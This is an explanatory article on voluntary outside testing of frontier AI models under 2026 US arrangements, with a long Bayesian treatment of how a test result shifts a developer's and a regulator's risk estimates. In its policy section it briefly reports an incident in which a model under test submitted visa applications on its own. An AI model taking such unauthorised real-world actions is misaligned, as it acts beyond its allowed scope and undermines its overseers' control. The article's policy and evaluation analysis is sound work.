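# Voluntary third-party testing of frontier AI models and the credibility of a developer's own risk estimate

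## What is voluntary third-party certification of a frontier AI model?

In voluntary third-party certification, a company chooses to have its product examined by an outside body, which then states its findings under its own name. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their dangers include helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons and acting in ways that nobody at the company intended, and these are hard to see from outside the company that built the model. Outside bodies already test frontier models, and six large American companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but nobody yet issues a generally accepted certificate that a frontier model is safe enough to release.

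The arrangement has three parties. The developer builds the model and decides whether to commission outside tests. The evaluator, which may be a private firm, a non-profit group or a government institute, carries out the tests. The regulator is the public body whose belief about the model's risk affects what the developer may do, such as whether it can sell the model freely or has to hold it back. Many industries have a single regulator with statutory authority, but in the United States a handful of offices with little statutory authority currently fill this role for AI, so "the regulator" here means whichever of them is deciding.

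The developer usually knows the model best, but it also earns money from releasing it, so other people discount its assurances, however often it repeats them. It can't publish all its evidence, because it has good reason to keep security details and the results of weapons-related tests private. An evaluator with no stake in the release can examine the private material and publish a conclusion. Others can then rely on that conclusion, much as investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the invoices. However, an evaluator paid by the developer may have a stake in the release after all.

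### Tests, audits and certificates

People use "evaluation", "audit", "assurance" and "certification" loosely in this field, though the work behind the words differs a good deal.

In a test, the evaluator gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and records how far it gets. The results are evidence of what the model can do or tends to do.

An audit examines the company, and an auditor could complete one without querying the model. The auditor checks whether the developer's monitoring is running, whether staff follow up on its alerts, and whether the people who could halt a release see the reports.

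A certificate is a statement that a product or company met a named standard on a given date. It can be based on tests, an audit or both, but it needs a standard and a body that others accept as competent to judge.

The work also calls for people with different expertise. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assurance, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behavior and attack scenarios, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and the evidence for them. Desai thinks neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A new product from the American accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC tries to combine the two. It pairs SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants review a technology company's controls, with certification under a standard called AIUC-1. The package includes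 technical testing of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), repeated every quarter. A software certificate can quickly become outdated because the developer may change the model, the tools it can use or the safeguards around it, so that earlier findings no longer describe the product customers have.

Testing a model provides the most direct evidence of whether it is dangerous. A clean audit provides indirect evidence. It gives readers more reason to think the company would notice and contain a dangerous model, and to believe the company's own test results. A certificate reduces these findings to "met" or "not met", so readers who don't know how demanding the standard was learn little from it.

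### How developers state risk

Developers usually describe a model's risk with words such as "low" or with categories, and seldom publish a probability, such as a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), for example, has two capability levels that require safeguards. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

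A rating of this kind describes a capability and comes with a promise about safeguards, but it cannot be converted into a probability. Someone who reads that a model is High in cybersecurity, and that the company considers its safeguards sufficient, cannot tell whether the staff put the chance of a disaster at one in twenty or one in twenty thousand. Companies have good reasons not to give a probability. Nobody has a long enough record of frontier models to calculate frequencies, and a precise figure might suggest knowledge that the company does not have. A precise figure is also easier to hold against a company later. But the vagueness makes it hard to tell whether an outside test confirms or contradicts the developer's view.

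A developer's stated estimate is the level of risk it announces, and its held estimate is the level it believes. The two can differ. A company might announce less risk than it believes there is to make a release easier, or conceivably more, out of caution or to look responsible. A word like "low" is compatible with a wide range of held estimates, so outsiders will have trouble detecting either kind of misstatement.

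### What is voluntary in the United States

As of December 2026, federal policy on outside scrutiny of frontier models relies mainly on two arrangements that developers enter voluntarily. The government examines the model in the first, and an outside party hired by the developer does so in the second.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, creating a voluntary process for giving the government early access to frontier AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily ask whether a model still under development qualifies.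 If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't measure how useful a model would be to someone building a biological weapon. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a compulsory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

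The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists ways the scheme could miss risks. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. The briefing also notes that a developer that joins may get closer security collaboration with defense and civilian agencies, but may face more probing questions about the model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Taking part therefore has a downside even for a developer that is confident of the result.

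Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. The order called for a framework by August 1, and officials finished it on schedule, according to a White House official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They then briefed a group of companies on it. On August 4, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on September 9, when advocacy groups urged the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). As Semafor pointed out, companies that were not at the briefing would be opting into terms they had not seen. The secrecy also weakens whatever public trust a developer might gain by taking part, because people who know neither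 the benchmark nor the threshold can conclude very little from the fact that a model was reviewed.

The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The document runs to two pages, one of them largely signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that quotes from it at some length, gives its starting point as the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company is to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

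1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
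3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer is an audit, as defined above. The outside body assesses whether the company's controls are working, not whether the model is dangerous, so a developer with modest controls could get a favorable report if they work as designed. The reports go to a committee of the company's board. As the press accounts describe them, none of the four layers includes sending the reports to a government body, so a report could change a regulator's mind only if someone decided to share it.

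The Accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledged that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Congress has proposals before it, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI.

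The Accord also came without dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, and the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) says this "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. (SpaceX appears on this list in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.) The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because the deadline for hiring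 an auditor comes a month before the one for the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check.

Desai points out that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai describes two ways this might go wrong without anyone lying. A firm might agree to a narrow scope, test properly and issue a favorable report that customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Or the firm that assesses the controls might have helped design them. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of the assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited assurance and would benefit from such rules, which is a reason for some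 caution about the remedies, but the gap itself is clear from the four layers.

A developer may be free to decline a test and still have much at stake in what officials believe about its model. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an incident at Anthropic in October spurred the task force to its first "action". A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Congressional Research Service mentions a more forceful intervention, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

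### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Those officials can use Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, to work out how far a test result should change their estimate of the danger. They need to know how likely they thought the danger was before the test, and how likely the result would be if the danger were real and if it were not. The probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is called their prior, and the probability they give it afterwards is their posterior.

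In this example, a model is either dangerous or safe. Before any test, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, and the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance. An evaluator has a test that raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones. The developer and the regulator both know and accept these error rates. The numbers are illustrative, and people rarely know a real test's error rates this well.

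The regulator can do the sum by imagining 1,000 models that look just like this one. On its prior, 400 of them are dangerous and 600 are safe. The test raises an alarm for 360 of the dangerous ones and misses 40. It passes 540 of the safe ones and raises a false alarm for 60. That makes 580 passes in all, of which 40 belong to dangerous models, and 40 out of 580 is 6.9%. There are 420 alarms, 360 of them correct, and 360 out of 420 is 85.7%. In symbols, the first of these is

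P(dangerous | pass) = (0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.58 ≈ 6.9%

where the vertical bar means "given". The developer can do the same sum with 50 dangerous models in 1,000 instead of 400:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Developer | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 5% | 40% |
| After a pass | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| After an alarm | 32.1% | 85.7% |

These figures are quicker to calculate with odds than with probabilities. An alarm is nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one (90% against 10%), so it multiplies anyone's odds of danger by nine, and a pass divides them by nine. The regulator begins at odds of 2 to 3. An alarm makes that 18 to 3, or 6 to 1, which is 85.7%. A pass makes it 2 to 27, which is 6.9%. The factor of nine is the same for everyone who accepts the test's error rates, but two people who start from different odds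 can see the same result, both reason correctly and still disagree. The regulator is more worried after a pass than the developer was before the test, and the developer is less worried after an alarm than the regulator was at the start.

The size of the factor depends on how accurate the test is. If it were right only 60% of the time, the factor would be 1.5, and the regulator's estimate would fall from 40% to 30.8% after a pass or rise to 50% after an alarm. A test that was right half the time should not change anyone's estimate.

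The developer and the regulator agree entirely about how the test works, but they disagree about how likely the model is to pass because they disagree about how likely it is to be safe. The developer thinks the model is probably safe and puts the chance of a pass at 86%. The regulator puts it at 58%, based on 580 passes in its imagined 1,000.

Suppose the developer chooses whether to run the test, as it does under the voluntary arrangements of 2026. A pass would lower the regulator's risk estimate from 40% to 6.9%, close to the developer's own 5%. The developer thinks a pass is very likely, but by its own figures there is about a one-in-seven chance of an alarm, which would raise the regulator's estimate to 85.7%. Should the developer expect, on balance, that paying for the test will bring the regulator's estimate closer to 5%? And will the estimate actually move closer, given that the regulator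 knows the developer could have declined the test?

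## What does the theorem "information validates the prior" say?

The developer should expect the test to bring the regulator closer to its own view, at least on average. By the developer's figures for the test that is right 90% of the time, the regulator's estimate would come out, on average, at

0.86 × 6.9% + 0.14 × 85.7% ≈ 17.9%

This figure is an expected posterior, the average of the regulator's possible posteriors weighted by how likely the developer thinks each result is. No single result would leave the regulator at 17.9%, and 12 of those 17.9 points come from the alarm, which the developer considers unlikely. Still, 17.9% is much closer to the developer's 5% than the regulator's prior of 40% was.

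Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved in *Information Validates the Prior* that this happens quite generally. When two people disagree, each expects a more informative test to bring the other's estimate closer, on average, to her own prior. Below, "the validation theorem" refers to this result. The two people in the paper are Anne and Bob. Here, Anne is an AI developer and Bob is a regulator, a case the paper does not cover.

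The theorem assumes that both people use Bayes' rule, accept the same error rates for the test, know each other's priors and don't treat the other's disagreement as evidence. A developer that thought the regulator might know something it didn't would have to revise its 5% before applying the theorem. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, call priors that ignore the other person's view "dogmatic", but point out that the qualitative results also hold for two people who began with the same prior and then received different private information. Either way, the developer has to start from the estimate it actually believes, so a company that announces 5% but believes 30% should expect an informative test to move the regulator towards 30%.

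### When is one test more informative than another?

Kartik and colleagues use a definition from the statistician David Blackwell. Test A is more informative than test B if someone could produce B's results by adding noise to A's, without knowing anything more about the model under test.

For example, an evaluator has the test that is right 90% of the time. After each run she tosses two coins, and if both land heads, she reports the opposite of what she found. Her reports are then right 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. Since coin tosses can turn the 90% test into a 70% test, the 90% test is more informative. The coins must have the same chance of landing heads whether the model is dangerous or safe, because otherwise the tosses would themselves provide information about the model.

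Blackwell showed that this definition picks out the tests that are more valuable for making decisions, in a standard sense. This guarantee is so strong that many pairs of tests can't be ranked. Compare the 90% test with one that catches 99% of dangerous models but passes only half of the safe ones. Coin tosses can't turn either test into the other, so the theorem doesn't settle which should move the regulator further. Direct calculation shows that the developer would expect the regulator to end up at 30.5% on average after the 99% test and 17.9% after the 90% test. Kartik and colleagues leave open whether a looser way of comparing tests would be enough for their result.

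This matters for AI because an evaluator might run one set of tests for hacking skill and another for knowledge of biological weapons, and neither set is likely to be a noisy copy of the other. But running and reporting both sets is always at least as informative as running and reporting only one, since a reader can ignore the extra results.

### What has to be in order?

With only two possibilities, dangerous and safe, the theorem needs nothing further. With three or more it needs two kinds of ordering.

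Suppose a model is harmless, moderately harmful or severely harmful, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Someone's estimate is now the mean of these scores, weighted by the probability she gives each state.

The monotone likelihood ratio property concerns the test. It holds if the results can be ranked so that a higher one always favors higher states over lower ones. In symbols, for any higher result s′ and lower result s, and any higher state w′ and lower state w,

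P(s′ | w′) × P(s | w) ≥ P(s′ | w) × P(s | w′)

Suppose a test gives a high score to 10% of harmless models, 40% of moderately harmful ones and 80% of severely harmful ones, and a low score to the rest. The odds of a high score are 1 to 9, 2 to 3 and 4 to 1 respectively. These odds rise with harm, so the property holds. If only 20% of severely harmful models scored high, a high score would be evidence for moderate harm over both severe harm and no harm. The property would then fail, because neither score would consistently indicate greater harm.

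The two priors are likelihood-ratio ordered, with the regulator more worried, if the regulator's probability for each state divided by the developer's never falls as the states get worse. For example, if the developer assigns 90%, 8% and 2% to the harmless, moderate and severe states and the regulator assigns 50%, 30% and 20%, the ratios are 0.56, 3.75 and 10, so the priors are ordered. If the developer instead assigns 70%, 10% and 20% and the regulator assigns 40%, 50% and 10%, the ratios are 0.57, 5 and 0.5. These priors are not ordered, even though the regulator's mean is higher (0.7 against 0.5, scoring the states 0, 1 and 2). The regulator thinks harm is likely but would probably be moderate, while the developer thinks harm is less likely but would probably be severe.

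Both conditions always hold when there are only two states. Any set of results can be ranked by how strongly each one points to danger, and if two people disagree, one of them thinks danger is more likely than the other does.

### The theorem and its three claims

Write m_D for the developer's prior mean and m_R for the regulator's, and let E_D stand for an average taken with the developer's probabilities. If the priors are ordered with the developer less worried, and both tests have the monotone likelihood ratio property, then

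m_D ≤ E_D[regulator's posterior mean, better test] ≤ E_D[regulator's posterior mean, worse test] ≤ m_R

where "better" means more informative in Blackwell's sense. A mirror-image line holds for the regulator, which expects the developer to come towards its own figure. With two states the means are just probabilities of danger, and the running example works out as follows.

| How often the test is right | Regulator after a pass | Regulator after an alarm | Chance of an alarm, according to the developer | Where the developer expects the regulator to end up, on average |
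| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 50% | 41% | 38.7% |
| 70% | 22.2% | 60.9% | 32% | 34.6% |
| 90% | 6.9% | 85.7% | 14% | 17.9% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Going from a coin toss to a test that is right 70% of the time lowers the average estimate the developer expects from the regulator by little more than 5 points, while going from 70% to 90% lowers it by almost 17 more. A mediocre test therefore costs money and, by the developer's own reckoning, hardly changes the regulator's mind. A perfect test brings the average down to 5%, because the regulator ends up at either 0% or 100% and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance of 100%.

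Kartik and colleagues separate three claims inside the theorem, which need different assumptions.

| Claim | What the test needs | What the priors need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction: the regulator moves towards the developer's prior, on average | Monotone likelihood ratio property | The regulator gives at least as much probability as the developer to "this bad or worse", at every level |
| No overshooting: the regulator does not move past it, on average | Nothing | Likelihood-ratio ordering |
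| Intensity: a more informative test moves the regulator further | Monotone likelihood ratio property, for the more informative test only | Likelihood-ratio ordering |

The condition on the priors in the top row, first-order stochastic dominance, is weaker than likelihood-ratio ordering. The intensity claim implies the other two because every test is at least as informative as a useless one, which leaves the regulator's belief unchanged, and at most as informative as a perfect one, which brings the regulator's average belief exactly to the developer's prior.

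Kartik and colleagues describe the conditions on the priors as "essentially necessary" and show how to construct tests for which the claims are false when the conditions fail. These constructions work for the disordered pair above, where the developer's prior is 70%, 10% and 20% (mean 0.5) and the regulator's is 40%, 50% and 10% (mean 0.7).

Suppose a test reveals only whether the harm is severe. If it is, the regulator's estimate of expected harm rises to 2. If it isn't, the regulator is left with odds of 40 to 50 between harmless and moderate, and its estimate falls to 0.56. The developer gives severe harm a 20% chance, so it expects the regulator's estimate to average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.56 ≈ 0.84 after the test. The regulator started at 0.7, so the developer expects the test to make the regulator more worried, even though the developer is the less worried of the two.

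If the test instead reveals only whether the model is harmless, the regulator's estimate becomes 0 for a harmless model and 1.17 otherwise. The developer gives "not harmless" a 30% chance, so it expects the regulator's estimate to fall to 0.35 on average, past the developer's own estimate of 0.5.

Both of these tests are well ordered, and the priors cause the problem. A badly ordered test can also move the regulator's estimate in the wrong direction, even when the priors are well ordered.

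People who work on AI risk do disagree in the way the disordered pair does, with one side expecting frequent, manageable damage and the other expecting either almost no harm or a catastrophe. In such a pair, the developer can't rely on the theorem to forecast the regulator's mean. It can still apply the two-state version to a single question, such as whether severe harm is possible. But this developer puts the probability of that at 20% and the regulator puts it at 10%, so the developer should expect an informative test to raise the regulator's estimate.

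When the conditions hold, the theorem applies to more than the mean of the scores 0, 1 and 2. Kartik and colleagues point out that these scores are arbitrary, and that any scores that never fall as the states get worse would also work. For example, if severe harm scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the mean is the probability of severe harm, so the theorem applies to that probability too.

### Why it is true

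Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) gave a short four-step proof for two states in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, an earlier version of the paper.

1. Since a test result multiplies everyone's odds of danger by the same factor, the ratio between the two sides' odds never changes. The regulator's odds are 12.67 times the developer's before the test (2 to 3 against 1 to 19) and after any result.

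2. The regulator's posterior is therefore a fixed function of the developer's. If the developer ends up at probability x, the regulator ends up at

   T(x) = 12.67x / (12.67x + 1 − x)

This function maps 0 to 0, 5% to 40%, 32.1% to 85.7% and 100% to 100%. It rises steeply at first and then flattens. This makes it concave, which means that a straight line between any two points on the curve lies below it.

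3. By the developer's own reckoning, no test can change its own estimate on average. If it expected to be less worried tomorrow, it should be less worried today. A better test does spread its possible posteriors further apart. They are 2.2% and 10.9% with the 70% test, 0.6% and 32.1% with the 90% test, and 0% and 100% with a perfect one, and each pair averages 5% under the developer's weights.

4. Spreading the inputs of a concave function while keeping their average fixed lowers the average of the outputs. Blackwell proved in 1953 that adding noise to a test raises a person's expectation of any concave function of her posterior, or at least never lowers it. The regulator's posterior is such a function of the developer's, so a better test lowers what the developer expects of the regulator.

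If the developer were more worried than the regulator, the multiplier would be below one and the curve would bend the other way. A better test would then raise the risk estimate the developer expects the regulator to reach, again moving it towards the developer's own.

With three or more states, one person's posterior is still a function of the other's, but Kartik and colleagues note that this function is neither concave nor convex, even when the priors are ordered. The published proof takes another route, which can be illustrated with the example of the evaluator and her coins. Suppose she runs the 90% test and announces the scrambled result first and the true one later.

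Suppose the scrambled result is a pass, which puts the regulator's estimate at 22.2% and the developer's at 2.2%. By the same logic as in step 3, the regulator expects the true result to leave its estimate at 22.2% on average. The developer is less worried, so it thinks a true pass is more likely than the regulator does, and it expects the regulator's estimate to fall to 11.0% on average. If the scrambled result is an alarm, the regulator's estimate is 60.9%, and the developer expects the true result to lower it to 32.8% on average. The developer thinks a scrambled pass has a 68% chance and a scrambled alarm 32%. Averaging over the two, it expects the regulator's estimate to be 34.6% after the scrambled result and 17.9% after the true one.

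The same argument works for any number of states. Bayes' rule multiplies both people's probabilities by the same likelihoods, so if their priors are ordered, their beliefs are still ordered after the scrambled result. Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, the less worried person expects lower scores on the better test, and a lower score lowers the regulator's mean.

### A simple case: weighted averages

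In many textbook problems the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the test result. Suppose the question is how many hours of work a model would save an attacker, the test gives an unbiased but noisy measurement, and both the uncertainty and the noise follow normal (bell-shaped) curves. Then

posterior mean = (1 − α) × prior mean + α × measurement

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the test gets better. The developer expects an unbiased measurement to come out, on average, at its own prior mean. So it expects the regulator to land at

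(1 − α) × m_R + α × m_D

If the developer's prior estimate is 10 hours and the regulator's is 50, the developer expects the regulator's estimate to be 40 hours after a test with α = ¼, 20 after one with α = ¾, and 10 after a perfect one. All three claims follow from the formula. The developer's confidence in its own prior doesn't affect these expectations, because α depends only on the noise in the test and the regulator's uncertainty.

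### Disagreement shrinks on average, though not always

A corollary of the theorem is that, under the same conditions, both people expect a more informative test to do more to reduce their disagreement, measured as the distance between the two means.

In the running example, the two sides' estimates begin 35 points apart. A pass on the 90% test narrows the gap to 6.3 points, with the regulator at 6.9% and the developer at 0.6%. An alarm widens it to 53.6 points, with the regulator at 85.7% and the developer at 32.1%. Before the test, the developer, which thinks an alarm unlikely, expects an average gap of 12.9 points, and the regulator expects 26.2. Both expected gaps are smaller than the initial 35 points.

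The proof uses the fact that no result can reverse the order of the two estimates, so the gap is always the regulator's posterior minus the developer's. The developer expects its own posterior to average 5% whichever test is run. Anything that lowers the posterior it expects the regulator to hold therefore shrinks the gap it expects by the same amount.

An alarm still widens the gap by more than half. It raises the regulator's estimate by about 46 percentage points and the developer's by only 27, because the developer started so close to zero. Kartik and colleagues show that for any two people with different priors, there is some test with a result that drives them further apart. But a result can't move them in opposite directions, so a developer that accepts the test's error rates and claims to be reassured by an alarm that makes the regulator more worried has made a mistake.

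The corollary also depends on measuring disagreement in percentage points. The regulator's odds are 12.67 times the developer's both before and after the test, so their disagreement, measured as a ratio of odds, doesn't shrink unless a test settles the matter completely. Percentage points are probably the better measure here, since a regulator that compares expected costs needs a probability, but Kartik and colleagues call the difference in means a coarse measure.

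### An older result from codebreaking

A theorem similar to the two-state theorem dates from the 1940s. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good (1965) studied the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis, and called its logarithm the "weight of evidence". One theorem on the list, which Good credits to Alan Turing, is that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is positive unless the experiment is irrelevant. If a model is safe, the 90% test multiplies the odds of safety by nine with a chance of 0.9 and divides them by nine with a chance of 0.1. The weight of evidence, in base-ten logarithms, is then +0.95 or −0.95, with an average of +0.76.

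Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved the matching statement about probabilities: someone's posterior for the true state, averaged over the results that state would produce, is never below her prior. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show a five on one throw in five. If the die is loaded, a single throw has an 80% chance of showing another number, which would mislead her slightly by lowering her probability to 9.64%. A five would raise it to 11.8%, and the average is 10.064%. Francetich and Kreps asked many economists and statisticians whether they knew the general fact, and none did, though none was surprised by it.

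With two states, Francetich and Kreps's result is equivalent to the validation theorem, as Kartik and colleagues note. The running example shows why. The regulator's posterior after the 90% test will average 77.8% if the model is dangerous and 14.8% if it is safe. Francetich and Kreps's result guarantees that the regulator's prior of 40% lies between these two figures. Anyone forecasting the regulator's average posterior has to weight the two figures by her own probabilities that the model is dangerous or safe. The regulator uses weights of 40% and 60% and gets 40%, her prior. The developer uses weights of 5% and 95% and gets 17.9%. With more than two states, neither result implies the other.

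*Posterior Probabilities* (2022) extends the older result from averages to whole distributions. When a state is true, its posterior probability is more likely to exceed any given threshold, so the higher average does not depend on a few extreme results.

### Do people expect this?

The theorem describes what a developer should expect if everyone reasons by Bayes' rule. Agranov and Detkova ran an online experiment with about 600 Americans to test whether people do expect this. Participants estimated the probability that factual statements were true, such as that rhino horn is made of keratin. In the part relevant to the theorem, about 200 of them learned that a group of earlier participants had all given a particular probability, and that each had then received a hint that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. The 200 had to predict the group's new average estimate without seeing the hints.

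People who shared the group's prior expected little or no change on average, roughly in line with the theory. People who disagreed with the group expected it to move towards their own view, even on politically charged statements. But the accuracy of the hints made hardly any difference to how far they expected the group to move, mainly because participants thought others would respond weakly to any hint, however accurate, and more weakly than others actually did. A developer with the same instincts would see little point in paying for the 90% test when a 70% test was available. If the regulator does follow Bayes' rule, that developer would give up nearly 17 points of expected movement.

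## Does the regulator end up at the developer's estimate?

The regulator may end up close to the developer's estimate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The 17.9% in the running example is the developer's forecast, calculated with its own probabilities. The regulator puts the chance of a pass at 58%, compared with the developer's 86%, and expects its own estimate to stay at 40% on average, however good the test is.

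The regulator expects the test to raise the developer's estimate from 5% to an average of 0.58 × 0.6% + 0.42 × 32.1% ≈ 13.8%. Both sides can therefore welcome the same test, because each expects it to move the other's estimate towards its own. The same pattern appears in *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), which models an adviser and a decision maker who disagree. The adviser expects evidence to persuade the decision maker, while the decision maker expects it to leave her own decision unchanged on average and to shift the adviser towards her view.

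### The result depends on the model

The regulator's average estimate after the 90% test depends on whether the model is actually dangerous, not on either forecast. It is 14.8% if the model is safe and 77.8% if it is dangerous. If the developer wrongly believes the model is safe, the test it paid for will, on average, nearly double the regulator's estimate.

Further tests widen the split. The table gives the average estimates after several 90% tests, assuming the tests' errors are independent.

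| Number of tests | Regulator, if the model is safe | Developer, if the model is safe | Regulator, if the model is dangerous | Developer, if the model is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 3.7% | 77.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 1.1% | 93.8% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The developer's and regulator's estimates do converge, but to values near 0% or near 100%. After five tests, the developer's forecast of the regulator's estimate is 6.1%, very close to the developer's own prior of 5%. Of those 6.1 points, 4.9 come from the 5% chance that the model is dangerous and the regulator ends up almost certain of it. The forecast approaches 5% because it is an average over two outcomes, both far from 5% in relative terms.

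The independence assumption matters a lot because five runs of one benchmark that all miss the same kind of danger provide little more evidence than one run.

### Why opinions merge, and where

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. Two people start with different probabilities for an endless stream of observations, which they both watch. If the first person gives some probability to everything the second thinks possible, the second can be certain that their forecasts of all future events will eventually agree. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, note that the theorem also means the first person's forecasts eventually become accurate if the second person's probabilities are the ones that actually generate the data.

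QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by tracking the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to everything observed so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio settles at a positive, finite number. Once it has settled, new observations are about equally surprising to both people, so they are now making the same predictions.

If the model can only be either safe or dangerous, the regulator's odds of danger stay at 12.67 times the developer's. If it is safe, passes accumulate and both sets of odds shrink towards zero, so the gap between the two probabilities shrinks towards zero too. After three straight passes, the regulator puts the probability of danger at 0.09% and the developer puts it at 0.007%. If the model is dangerous, both sets of odds grow without limit and both probabilities approach 100%.

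The regulator's and developer's estimates both converge on the truth because whether the model is dangerous determines how often the tests raise an alarm. In the long run, a safe model sets off 10% of the tests and a dangerous one 90%, so anyone who accepts the error rates can tell which kind of model it is. The priors affect how many tests each side needs. If the model is dangerous, three tests bring the regulator's estimate of the probability of danger to 93.8% on average and the developer's only to 78.9%, because the developer started with a lower estimate.

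This can fail if someone rules out a possibility. A developer with a prior of exactly 0% would stay at 0% after any number of alarms. In one of QuantEcon's examples, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time, and they never agree, however many times the coin is tossed.

Merging can also be slow. In another QuantEcon example, a skeptic who expects 11% heads and an optimist who expects 89% watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The largest gap between their probabilities for any event starts at 0.99 and is still 0.23 after 600 tosses. The gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes about four times as many tosses.

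The distance can also grow from one observation to the next, even on average. In a QuantEcon example with five states, scored 1 to 5, the distance starts at 0.20 and after the first observation averages 0.23 by one person's probabilities and 0.30 by the other's. In the same example, the gap between their means, the measure Kartik and colleagues use, falls from 0.80 to an average of 0.30 by the first person's probabilities and 0.35 by the other's. Whether the two people have come closer therefore depends on the measure, as it does with odds and percentage points. A regulator deciding about one release has only a handful of tests to go on, so the long-run theorem gives it little assurance that its estimate will end up near the developer's.

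### What agreeing to a test reveals

If a developer is so confident that a test will vindicate it, its willingness to take one might seem to show that it believes its own stated estimate. It does show something, but less than that. (The model of optional testing in Kartik and colleagues' paper has no stated estimate in it, so what follows is an application of their theorem to the running example.)

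Let p be the developer's held estimate. The developer expects the 90% test to bring the regulator to

(1 − p) × 14.8% + p × 77.8%, or 0.148 + 0.630p

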